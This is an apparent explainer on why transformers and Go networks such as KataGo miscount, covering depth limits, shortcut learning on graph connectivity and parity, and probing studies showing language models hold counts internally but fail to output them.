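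Merrill and Sabharwal suggest a general reason for the limit, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. Transformers process all tokens at the same time, which makes it practical to train them on huge amounts of text. But a computation that finishes in a few parallel steps cannot include a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. They speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Minsky and Papert had described a similar limitation in perceptrons, which compute every unit's output at once and so cannot use one result to decide what to examine next.

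### Doubling the reach

All of this assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit. A more practical question is how many layers a given graph requires. The two ends of a 64-node path are 63 edges apart, so if information moves one edge per layer, it needs 63 layers to get from one end to the other. But if every layer doubles each node's reach, as in the method for telling one ring from two, the reach grows from 1 to 64 in six layers. For a 128-node path, the first method needs 127 layers and the second needs seven.

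In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky prove that transformers can use this kind of doubling. One layer can imitate one round of messages among the machines in the one-versus-two-cycles problem, so known methods for such machines give a transformer that finds the connected parts of a graph. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes.

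They also prove that a transformer with too few layers cannot tell one cycle from two, provided that the unproved conjecture about one versus two cycles holds and the network's width stays well below the length of the paths. The machines can imitate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its layers, so a transformer that succeeded with fewer layers would give the machines a faster method than most experts believe possible.

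Their experiments suggest that trained networks have the same limit. The task was to follow a chain of references in a string of 100 letters. In one hop, the network finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string baebcabebdea, for example, one hop from the final a leads to b, and a second hop leads to c. Networks with four layers learned to do up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16. Their attention patterns closely resembled the construction in the proof.

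*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, in which Merrill and Sabharwal returned to the subject in 2025, gives an explicit recipe for connectivity. The network keeps a table B that records, for every pair of nodes i and j, whether a path of limited length joins them. It starts with the edges and then applies the same rule repeatedly:

new B(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both B(i, k) and B(k, j) are true

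Each application doubles the length of the paths that the table covers. An application takes two layers, one to check every possible midpoint k and one to combine the results. Setting up the table takes 17 layers and reading the answer takes one, so a graph with n nodes needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 30 layers for 64 nodes and 32 for 128.

By this formula, a transformer with 80 layers, like one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, could handle graphs with about 2.1 billion nodes. The paper calls this practically unbounded, but the recipe also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of i, j and k. That is about 262,000 blank tokens for 64 nodes, about 2 million for 128, and around 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, which no computer could process. The theorem shows that 80 layers can be enough for large graphs, but it doesn't give a usable method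 for them.

Adding width helps much less than adding layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input length. The paper also tests transformers on tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, another task thought to lie outside TC0. At a fixed width, the networks needed about five more layers each time the series doubled in length. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more rearrangements. These figures come from the best of several training runs at each size, so they show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

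Yehudai and colleagues' wide two-layer transformer can distinguish one ring from two. This doesn't contradict the theorem about width, because the transformer relies on a per-token network that can compute any function, however complex, and the theorem applies only to networks without such unlimited computation.

The most precise result so far comes from Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They studied a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the layer's input. They proved that L layers are enough for every graph of diameter up to 3^L, and that, if no weight is negative, any such network fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

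The reach triples with each layer because attention uses the table of known connections three times. Suppose the table already connects each node to every node within r steps. Two nodes up to 2r steps apart are then both connected to some node in between, so attention can link them. It adds the second node's connections to the first's, which extends the reach by another r steps, to 3r. The reach is 9 steps after two layers, 27 after three and 81 after four.

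Ye and colleagues also trained such networks and found the predicted boundary. A two-layer network was at least 99% accurate only for pairs of nodes up to 9 steps apart, and a three-layer network only for pairs up to 27 steps apart. The table compares how many layers each method needs for the path of 64 nodes.

| Method | Layers |
|---|---|
| Information moves one edge per layer | 63 |
| Reach doubles in every layer | 6 |
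| Reach triples in every layer (Ye and colleagues, simplified transformer) | 4 |
| Complete recipe, including setting up and reading the table (*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*) | 30 |

### Networks that pass messages along edges

In the most common type of graph neural network, each node has a vector. In every layer, each node uses the same rule to combine its vector with messages from its neighbours. Information therefore moves one edge per layer, as in the first row of the table.

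If the nodes have no labels, even unlimited depth is not enough to tell whether a graph is connected. A ring of six nodes has the same number of nodes and edges as two separate triangles, and every node in both graphs has two neighbours. If every node starts with the value 1, the first layer combines each node's 1 with two more 1s from its neighbours, so all twelve nodes get the same new value. Every later layer also gives all the nodes the same inputs. The network must therefore give the same answer for both graphs, however many layers it has, although only the ring is connected.

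The observers on the rings of 10 and 20 could tell their graphs apart only because each node had its own number. Without numbers, a node receives the same information whether two messages come from one distant node or from two nodes that look alike.

Unique labels remove this problem, but the network still needs many layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* restates a theorem by Loukas which says that, for some graphs with N edges, a network of this type can decide connectivity only if

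number of layers × √width is at least about N^(1/4)

The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. At a given width, 10,000 times as many edges require about ten times as many layers. A transformer would need only a fixed number of extra layers for the same increase, because attention can link nodes that share no edge. The theorem does not depend on any conjecture, and it holds even if each node can do unlimited computation between messages.

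Most layers of the convolutional networks in Go programs also pass information only between neighbouring points. The argument about the triangles doesn't apply to them, however, because the points of a Go board are not interchangeable as unlabelled nodes are. A convolution treats the point above differently from the point below and can detect the edge of the board.

### How much the theorems explain

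Nearly all of these theorems apply once inputs are large enough, and most do not give that size. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that recognises parity perfectly up to that length. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise say that their result does not rule out a transformer solving hard problems on short inputs. Ye and colleagues' limit is exact, but it applies to a simplified network without negative weights.

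The results also depend on details such as the type of attention, the numerical precision and the number of steps a model may write out before answering. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, adds that a model's failure doesn't show that its design makes success impossible, and that a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training has found them. The parity results illustrate both points.

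A Go board, with 361 points, is small by the standards of these theorems. Minsky and Papert's proof requires that no unit receives input from both ends of a figure, so it does not apply to the later layers of KataGo's network, which can receive information from every part of the board.

A mark passed from stone to stone could still need 198 layers to travel along a chain that winds back and forth across the whole board. But the ring attack works with much shorter chains. A ring of 24 stones can surround a five-by-five area. A mark spreading from one stone in both directions would meet itself on the far side after 12 layers, and KataGo's network has 40 blocks of layers.

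Wang and colleagues' comparison of board positions is also evidence against the explanation that the network simply lacks depth. By layer 26, KataGo's network had distinguished a closed ring from an open one. Many layers remained, but the network still evaluated the position incorrectly.

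## Second view: training stops at a shortcut that fails on rare cases

KataGo's network has enough layers to follow a whole ring of stones, so its mistakes may come from what it learned rather than a limit on what it can compute. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Once the network has learned a simple rule that gives the right answer on nearly all of them, the loss is low. The few examples on which the rule fails then have little effect on the weights, even if other weights would give the right answer every time. David Wu has described in detail how this could have happened in KataGo, and experiments on small graphs test the same idea more rigorously.

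### How a running total goes wrong on a ring

In an online discussion in early 2023, Wu compared a convolutional network to a game of telephone, in which information about a distant stone takes dozens of layers to arrive. Each layer also has its own weights, so training has to shape every step separately.

A simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along its stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty directly above it and receives a total of 3 from the stone on its right and 1 from the stone on its left. The network adds the stone's own liberty to each total, and sends 4 to the left and 2 to the right. It can also add all three numbers at this stone to get the count for the whole group, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

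This works for any group shaped like a line or a branching tree, because only one route connects any two of its stones, so each stone's total includes each liberty exactly once. In a ring, two routes connect any two stones, and a total that keeps moving eventually returns to where it started.

This example has 12 stones with five liberties. For simplicity, each liberty counts toward only one stone. At each step, the network adds one stone's liberties to the total and moves the total to the next stone. The table shows a total that moves in one direction.

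| Steps | Total if the stones form a line | Total if the stones form a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | 5 | 10 |
| 36 | 5 | 15 |

After 36 steps, the total has gone round the ring three times and counted every liberty three times. KataGo has 40 blocks of layers, which is enough for that many steps. Stopping after one lap would prevent the error, but the network would have to detect when a lap was complete, and the number of steps in a lap depends on the size of the ring.

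These figures illustrate a hypothesis and were not measured from KataGo's network. Wu was more than 70% confident that the hypothesis was broadly right but acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation.

### A set or a sum

Wu contrasts two rules that a network might learn. One collects all the empty points that touch the group into a set and counts them. A set includes each point only once, however many routes lead to it, so this rule is correct for every group.

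The other rule is a recursive sum, meaning that it applies the same calculation again at each neighbouring stone:

sum(s, from r) = empty(s) + Σ sum(t, from s)

Here empty(s) is the number of empty points next to stone s, r is the stone the calculation just came from, and t stands for each neighbour of s in the group except r. Wu adds a correction for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The rule prevents the calculation from stepping straight back to r, which is enough on a tree. On a ring, the calculation can return to its starting point without stepping back, so it continues until the network's last layer.

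Programmers often make the same mistake when they write a graph search and forget to record visited nodes. The search works on trees but fails on graphs with cycles. Keeping this record would make the recursive sum give the same answer as the set, but the network would need extra memory to store the record. Wu considers the set more elegant mathematically and the sum easier to compute.

KataGo's training games did little to favour the set over the recursive sum. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, but a few layers can recognise them as local shapes. The recursive sum would therefore give the right result in more than 99.9% of games.

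### Evidence for double counting

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. When he cut the ring, the error went away, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. This is possible because two stones that touch only diagonally can block an escape without belonging to the same group. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

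An online explainer about the attack questions whether double counting fully explains the error. KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties in its interior, so interior liberties alone do not cause the error. Wu replied that this supports his account, since KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. His reply answers the objection, but it shows only that rings trigger the error. A ring could also disrupt some calculation other than a running total.

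A more serious difficulty is that KataGo receives liberty counts as an input, so it should not need to work them out. Wu's comments on a related study of Go networks suggest an answer. Strong players care about how many moves it would take to capture a group, which can differ from its number of liberties, and the network has to work this out for itself. For example, a group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a connection before filling one of them. Leela Zero's network, which receives only the positions of the stones and which player moves next, misjudges rings in the same way.

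Wu's tests suggest that KataGo makes the same error with eyes, where double counting would do more damage. Two eyes make a group safe, so if the network counted a single eye twice, it would give the ring almost no chance of being captured. That would fit KataGo's estimates, which stay above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring.

Wang and colleagues found some indirect evidence inside the network by comparing how nine successive versions of KataGo, the last two of which had trained on rings, processed a position with a ring. All nine had similar internal values up to about layer 11, but the two retrained versions clearly differed from the others from about layer 21 onward. At layer 26, retraining had changed the same channels that respond when a ring closes. An error that builds up as a total travels round the ring would appear in later layers, as this one does, but so would many other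 errors. Other researchers made an early attempt to find a liberty-counting mechanism in a Go network but made little progress.

Retraining KataGo on rings improved its judgement within two months, as one would expect if it had lacked examples. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that an attack with a larger, oblong ring still beat a later version, so the new examples had probably not taught it the general rule.

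### A shortcut in a small transformer

KataGo is too large for anyone to read its rule directly from the weights. Ye and colleagues studied the same problem in much smaller networks, where they could measure how much each network relied on a shortcut and control its training data.

They trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The network received the full table of edges and had to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joined them. Training used a billion graphs, each only once. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of this size, so the network could not have succeeded by memorising them.

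A graph counted as solved only if the network was right about every pair of nodes. The network solved almost all new random graphs. It solved almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate cliques of ten nodes, where every node has an edge to every other node in its clique. An extensive search over training settings did not help, and neither did adding layers.

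Lack of depth cannot explain these failures. In tests, ordinary two-layer transformers had a reach of nine edges, the same as the simplified ones, and the ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart. The network failed on cliques even though all the nodes in a clique are only one edge apart.

The learned shortcut uses a node's degree, its number of edges. Ye and colleagues proved that the weights of their simplified transformer split into two parts that do different jobs if no weight is negative and renumbering the nodes does not change how a layer works. Trained networks came close to this form even when nothing forced them to.

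The algorithmic part gives each pair of nodes a score based on walks, which are routes along the edges that may revisit nodes or pause at them:

score(i, j) = Σ αₖ · (number of walks of k steps from i to j), for k from 0 to 3^L

L is the number of layers, and the αₖ are positive numbers. No walk joins two separate pieces of a graph, so the score is zero if i and j are not connected. If they are connected and within reach, the score is positive.

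The shortcut part ignores where the edges lead. In its simplest form, its score is

score(i, j) = degree(i) × degree(j)

This score is a good guide to whether two nodes are connected in the training graphs. Those graphs have about 15 edges on average, and about four of the 20 nodes have no edges. Nodes with several edges usually belong to the same large piece. But in two cliques of ten, every node has nine edges, so every pair scores 81 whether or not the two nodes are in the same clique.

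### Why the hardest examples taught the wrong rule

At the start of training, both parts grow because both raise the scores of easily recognised connected pairs. In an experiment with a one-layer network, this phase lasted about 200 of the 10,000 training steps. After that, the examples started to favour one part over the other.

Pairs of high-degree nodes in separate pieces of the graph weaken the shortcut, because it wrongly gives them high scores. Connected pairs that are too far apart for the algorithmic part to link have the opposite effect. The algorithmic part scores them at zero, so only the shortcut can raise their scores and lower the loss. If the training set contains enough of these pairs, training strengthens the shortcut.

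Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs with a diameter above nine from the training set and trained the same kind of two-layer transformer again. This time it solved the graphs made of two chains and did better on the two cliques. In the simplified one-layer network, where they could measure both parts, the algorithmic part came to account for nearly all the weights.

A one-layer network, which can reach nodes up to three edges away, learned best from graphs with diameters of up to three. When the maximum diameter was two, it solved short chains but failed on longer ones that were still within its reach. When the maximum was four, it had trouble learning the algorithm at all. A few graphs beyond its reach did no harm as long as the algorithmic part made up roughly 90% of the weights.

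This is strong evidence that training can miss an algorithm that a network can carry out, because changing only the data produced a different rule. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of depth, since a network with more reach would have had fewer pairs that only the shortcut could handle. The remedy also depends on knowing how far the network can reach, and the retrained two-layer network still can't connect nodes more than nine edges apart.

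KataGo's training games contained too few cases in which the wrong rule failed, so adding hard examples should help in Go. Adding them made the small transformer worse, because its random graphs contained too many cases that the right algorithm could not handle at the model's depth.

### Parity by counting

Researchers had already found that transformers can learn a fast method that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, simple machines with a fixed set of states. An automaton reads one symbol at a time and follows a fixed rule:

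new state = δ(old state, next symbol)

The one-bit program for parity is an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as any method that gets the same result as the automaton in far fewer layers than there are symbols, so a shortcut can be correct on every input. They proved that every automaton has one. As with paths in a graph, the network can repeatedly double the stretch of input it has covered, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For many automata, including the one for parity, a fixed number of layers is enough.

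Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few for the networks to have memorised the answers.

The remaining errors were systematic. For parity, a transformer can count the ones with attention, then convert the count into "odd" or "even" with the small per-token network. Standard components have no built-in way to alternate between two answers indefinitely, so the per-token network has to learn the answer for each count separately. If a count never appears in training, the answer for it may be wrong.

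Random strings of 100 binary digits have about 50 ones, and fewer than one in a billion has 80 or more. As this explanation predicts, the transformers became less accurate when the proportion of ones in the test strings differed from that in the training strings. Their accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Training them on higher position numbers helped, but they still made errors.

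Liu and colleagues ran the same tests on recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and apply the same update after each, and accuracy stayed at 100%. A string with 80 ones is just as rare for a recurrent network, but each step involves only one of two states and one of two symbols, and training covers all four combinations. Whether an input is rare enough to cause errors therefore depends on the network's intermediate computations as well as on how often the input appears.

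Recurrent networks also needed fewer labels during training. In the main experiments, the training data gave the correct state after every symbol. When the researchers hid most of these labels in a task that requires tracking the order of five objects, the transformers often failed to find a good solution, but the recurrent networks still found one. However, recurrent networks are slower because they must process the symbols one after another.

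### Why training has trouble with parity

The transformers in those experiments learned parity with a label at every position. Training is much harder when the only label is the parity of the whole string. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to the number of digits that affect the answer.

The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of digits that would each change the answer if only that digit is flipped. Flipping any digit changes the parity, so parity has sensitivity 5 on 11000. A function's average sensitivity is the mean of its sensitivity over all strings of n digits.

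| Function | Average sensitivity for n digits | Effect of small changes to the weights as strings get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | Grows steadily |
| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | Proportional to √n | Stays small |
| First digit | 1 | Stays small |

The last column describes networks that Hahn and Rofin trained on strings of 4 to 30 digits, with ten runs for each function and length. They measured sharpness, which is the average squared change in a network's output when one shifts all its weights by a tiny random amount. They also proved a lower limit on sharpness for a network that outputs +1 or −1. For very long strings, it is

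sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity ÷ n) − a small term

The small term shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, the ratio is 1 at every length, so even a tiny change to the weights causes large errors on long enough strings. For majority, the ratio shrinks towards zero, and the theorem sets no useful limit.

This fragility comes from layer normalisation, the step that Chiang and Cholak used to make their parity network confident. Changing one digit reverses the correct answer but has an effect of only about 1/n inside the network, so layer normalisation has to magnify that effect. It divides a token's values by their spread, which magnifies them greatly only if the spread is close to zero. A slight shift in the weights usually increases the spread and removes most of the magnification.

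Suitable weights for parity on long strings therefore occupy a tiny region surrounded by much worse weights. Training moves the weights in small steps towards lower loss, so it is unlikely to reach such a region. Even if it gets close, weights that are slightly off will work on short strings but fail on long ones. When Hahn and Rofin trained networks on 25-digit strings, sharpness, averaged over the 39 successful runs, rose steeply as the loss fell to zero.

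Another of their experiments shows more directly how this favours shortcuts. They generated random yes-or-no functions on the 1,024 ten-digit binary strings and trained transformers on the answers for 128, 256 or 512 of the strings. Across all the strings, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and even less so with fewer training examples. When several functions fit the examples, training tends to produce one whose answer depends on fewer digits.

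*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines these results with Liu and colleagues' account of counting. A per-token network that converts counts into parity has to switch between "odd" and "even" each time the count goes up by one, whereas computing majority takes only one switch. The paper argues that the frequent switching requires larger weights and makes the loss more sharply curved around the solution.

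Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a stronger result about random weights. They looked at strings of zero sensitivity, on which no single flip changes the answer. If one picks a transformer's weights at random, then with probability 1 it has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of zero sensitivity among the strings of length N, once N is large enough. D is the network's width and L its number of layers. Parity has no such strings at any length, so random weights have no chance of computing it with a fixed minimum confidence on all long strings. Majority has a vast number of them, because one flip rarely matters unless the vote is nearly tied. In experiments, transformers learned majority reliably, but those trained on parity did not reach the right pattern of sensitivity.

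The theorem covers only long strings. For a network with the width and depth of Meta's LLaMA 7B (D = 4,096 and L = 32), the formula gives about N⁵⁹. For lengths up to about 535 digits, this exceeds the total number of strings, so the theorem cannot apply to strings that short. It also rules out the function that reports the first digit, although transformers learn this function easily at moderate lengths. And it describes random weights, which training starts from and then changes. Hahn and Rofin likewise caution that their theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes.

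These results explain why a transformer that learns parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones. They don't explain why GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong, because far smaller transformers can learn parity for strings of 25 digits. Sensitivity also doesn't explain counting errors in general, because majority depends on a count and transformers learn it well.

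## Third view: language models hold the count but fail to report it

Depth and training difficulty may explain why transformers fail on long strings of digits, but language models also miscount lists of eleven common words. According to the third view, a model that miscounts often has the right number in its internal values but loses it in the last steps before the answer. Researchers can test this claim by reading those values and by changing them during a forward pass.

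### From proportions to totals

Attention computes a weighted average, and an average stays the same when everything in the input appears twice as often. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by repeating a whole sequence. The lists [apple, pear, apple] and [apple, pear, apple, apple, pear, apple] are both two-thirds apple, so an attention layer without position numbers gives the same output for both, although the second list has twice as many apples.

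To turn a proportion into a count, the network needs a second quantity, such as the length of the list, which it can get from position numbers. For example, two-thirds of a six-item list is four items.

In another method, the input ends with the word to be counted, and this last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each receives a weight of 1/c. A position number marks the last copy, so the layer can pass on 1/c, which the per-token network converts into c. The conversion gets harder as the count grows, because 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.17 but 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the per-token network needs a number of units proportional to the length of the longest list.

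### Width and vocabulary

A network can count every word at once if each word has its own axis. With a width of 3, the vectors could be (1, 0, 0) for apple, (0, 1, 0) for pear and (0, 0, 1) for plum. Averaging the vectors of [apple, pear, apple] and multiplying by the length gives (2, 1, 0), the count of each word. This method works whenever

d ≥ m

where d is the network's width and m is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary.

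With a width of 2 and four words, some vectors have to overlap or cancel. For example, apple could be (1, 0), pear (0, 1), plum (−1, 0) and fig (0, −1). The lists [apple, plum] and [pear, fig] then both add up to (0, 0), so the total does not show whether a list contains an apple. The paper proves that once the vocabulary is at least twice the width, no choice of vectors avoids such errors. In the worst case, the errors grow at least in proportion to the square root of the list's length.

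Small transformers trained from scratch, with widths from 16 to 64 and vocabularies from 16 to 512 tokens, followed this pattern. Errors rose with vocabulary size until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Extra width, layers and attention calculations delayed this but did not prevent it.

Most large language models do not meet the condition, because their vocabularies of words and word pieces are much larger than their widths. Qwen3-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a width of 4,096. But the condition applies to one method of counting, and the marked-token method works at much smaller widths. Yehudai and colleagues prove another limit, for networks of any depth that count the most common token. If the width d is less than the vocabulary size m, the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input must grow at least in proportion to √n · m^(1/d),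 where n is the length of the list. For Qwen3-8B, m^(1/d) is about 1.003, so this theorem gives almost no reason to attribute counting errors to the size of its vocabulary.

The paper's tests of four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters also point to training. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse at direct counting as lists grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had trained more heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, made much smaller errors, though their errors also grew with list length.

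### How counts crowd together

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, remove vocabulary from the problem. They analyse a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text with a marker at the end. If the text has n spaces and nothing else, the share of attention that goes to the spaces is

t(n) = n / (n + γ)

where γ is the marker's weight relative to one space. With γ = 1, the shares for one, two and three spaces are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75. They keep their order but get closer together.

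A readout that multiplies the share by a fixed number and rounds the result needs the gaps to be nearly equal, which requires a large γ. To count up to 100 spaces, the paper's construction gives the marker the weight of about 20,000 spaces, so the readout must multiply the shares by about 20,000.

Layer normalisation rescales every vector to a standard length, but it can still preserve a count when it comes after attention. Each extra space changes the vector's direction, so the count becomes an angle on a circular arc. The first part of the arc is almost straight, so the gaps between successive counts stay nearly equal for longer. Counting to 100 then takes a magnification of only about 1,000.

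The adjustable scale in ordinary layer normalisation can share this magnification with the readout. The largest weight vectors then need to grow only in proportion to L^(3/4) to count up to L, rather than in proportion to L as they do without normalisation. Normalisation placed before attention, without an adjustable scale, makes correct rounding impossible beyond a certain length.

Language models choose among separate tokens instead of rounding a number. For this kind of readout, the paper gives each possible count c the score

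score(c) = 2 · t(c) · t − t(c)²

where t is the share the network has computed. The count whose share is closest to t gets the highest score. For two spaces with γ = 1, the answers 1, 2 and 3 score 0.417, 0.444 and 0.438. The weights stay small at any length, but the winning margin shrinks. In trained networks, the smallest margin fell from about one in a thousand for counts up to 100 to about one in a million for counts up to 1,000.

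Shaffy and colleagues suggest that models fail on lists longer than those in training because their weights stopped growing when training ended. Their argument concerns a single layer with a rounding readout, so it is only a hypothesis for language models. The argument also cannot explain why models with dozens of layers make errors on lists of length eleven.

### Letters inside tokens

Counting the letters in a word poses an additional problem. A model might receive "strawberry" as the two tokens "straw" and "berry", each represented by a vector that does not list its letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned from other text that the first token contains one r and the second two.

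Letter counting therefore depends partly on knowledge, but the models often have that knowledge. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested for it by training a simple classifier on each layer's internal values to predict how often a letter occurs. Early layers of Llama and Qwen models contained the correct count, but later layers suppressed it.

Tokenization cannot explain errors on lists of whole words, where each item is one token. Ait Hou and colleagues also tested lists of random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words. All seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This rules out the simple theory that more tokens make a list harder to count. It does not show that extra tokens help, because the random strings are also easier to tell apart.

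### A direction the digit outputs do not read

The readout of a language model stores a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It compares each row with the vector h at the end of the prompt:

score(token) = row(token) · h

The model then usually writes the token with the highest score. A row's score depends only on the part of h that points in the row's direction, so h can contain information that doesn't affect the score.

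Researchers look for such information with a linear probe, a separate formula w · h + b. They fit w and b on prompts with known counts, then test the formula on new prompts. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) trained probes on Qwen, Mistral and Pythia models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to count the cats mentioned in a passage. The probes accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true count.

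The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the rows for the digits. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.032, and on average close to that of a random direction. Garcia then changed only the rows for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B, 36,864 numbers in all. The table gives the model's accuracy when it had to choose one of those nine digits.

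| Task | Original model | Nine rows changed | Probe, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting things in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Counting letters | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Adding single digits | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

When the passage-counting model could write freely, this repair lowered its accuracy from 7.2% to 0%. Before the repair, a token such as a space or a line break ranked above every digit on all 600 test prompts, which explains some of the low scores in this study. On more natural passages in a chat format, the unmodified model was right 88.7% of the time.

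A larger repair did carry over to free writing. Garcia added an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model's attention calculations and trained it. With these 7.67 million new parameters, the model reached 83.1% on a mix of passage counting, letter counting and addition. But such training can improve a model's counting as well as help it report a count it already has.

Garcia's comparison of adapters also weakens the geometric explanation, because better alignment with the digit outputs did not go with better counting. In one run, the attention adapter made the correct digit much easier for the readout to pick out, by Garcia's measure, but reached only 63.5% on passage counting. An adapter on the per-token networks reached 96.0%.

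### Ten apples

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied an even simpler task. Five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, had to count how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. All five models split the list into exactly ten tokens. The two Llama models answered 8 and 14, and the smallest Qwen model answered 8. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

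Probes recovered the count from nearly every layer, including those where the wrong answer became the top-scoring one. To find those layers, Venkatesh applied the readout to the vector after each layer, as if the network ended there. For every tested list of 8 to 15 apples, the top-scoring number in the smaller Llama model was 12 until layer 14, where the per-token network changed it to 8. The paper describes this step as overwriting the correct count, but the top-scoring number was already wrong before it.

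When Venkatesh switched off that part of layer 14, the model still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for twelve. An intervention on the larger Llama model worked better. Venkatesh replaced the output of the per-token network in layer 26 with an average from lists of ten different words, and the model was then right for 8, 9 and 11 apples and off by one for 10, 12 and 15. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples corrected this model's answer for ten, so its internal calculation depends on the format of the list.

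The probe results are weaker evidence than the ablation. For repeated words, Venkatesh trained the probes on only 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15, and the number of apples always equalled the length of the list. A probe that measured only the length of the prompt would do just as well. All five models failed when a banana replaced one of the ten apples, and one of the two Qwen models that had counted ten apples correctly still answered 10.

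### One mistake with several causes

If a late step overwrites the count in the same way in every model, one repair should help them all. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this on models that make the same mistake. Qwen 2.5 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 both tend to replace odd lengths with even numbers. Llama 3.1 usually answers too low, and OLMo 2 favours a few medium-sized numbers.

For each Qwen and Gemma model, the researchers chose a late layer and multiplied the output of its per-token network by −0.5. They used half of the odd-length failures to choose the layer and the other half to measure the effect. The change corrected about 20% of the failures in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 25% in the 14-billion-parameter one, but only 5.5% in Gemma. The same mistake therefore has at least partly different causes in the two families.

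Even in Qwen, the change was not a useful repair, because across the full test set it corrected 84 of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. An early trial had corrected six of eight failures, but those examples were too few and too selectively chosen to predict the overall effect.

Qwen already had the preference for even numbers before it was trained as a chat assistant. On common words, at lengths from 10 to 15, the 32-billion-parameter base model was 47 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones. Chat training widened the gap to 77 points. The researchers could not identify which training examples caused it.

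### Changing the count itself

A probe can find a count that the network never uses, because the count might only be a by-product of processing the list. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) distinguishes between information that a probe can find and information that affects the output, in transformers that count objects in images. To show that a language model uses the count, researchers have to change the count inside the model and see whether the answer changes too.

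Most of the successful interventions described above targeted something other than the probe's reading. Garcia retrained weights, and Venkatesh removed or replaced part of a layer. Ait Hou and colleagues did set the probe's reading to the true count, but this had no effect. They also shifted the whole internal vector from its average for the wrong answer towards its average for the correct one. This corrected 28% to 43% of failures in Qwen and Gemma, but cut Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on questions it had previously answered correctly.

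Dai and Fan (2026) ran the most direct test in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, long sequences of one repeated item. When they changed the count that a probe could read at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the answer almost always stayed the same. When they shifted the count at all the item positions, starting from the middle layers, the answer changed in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect.

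Those three models therefore use a count spread across the items, and the copy at the end of the prompt has little influence on the answer. In a second experiment that supports this, Dai and Fan replaced the internal values of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the model continue counting. The answer followed the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

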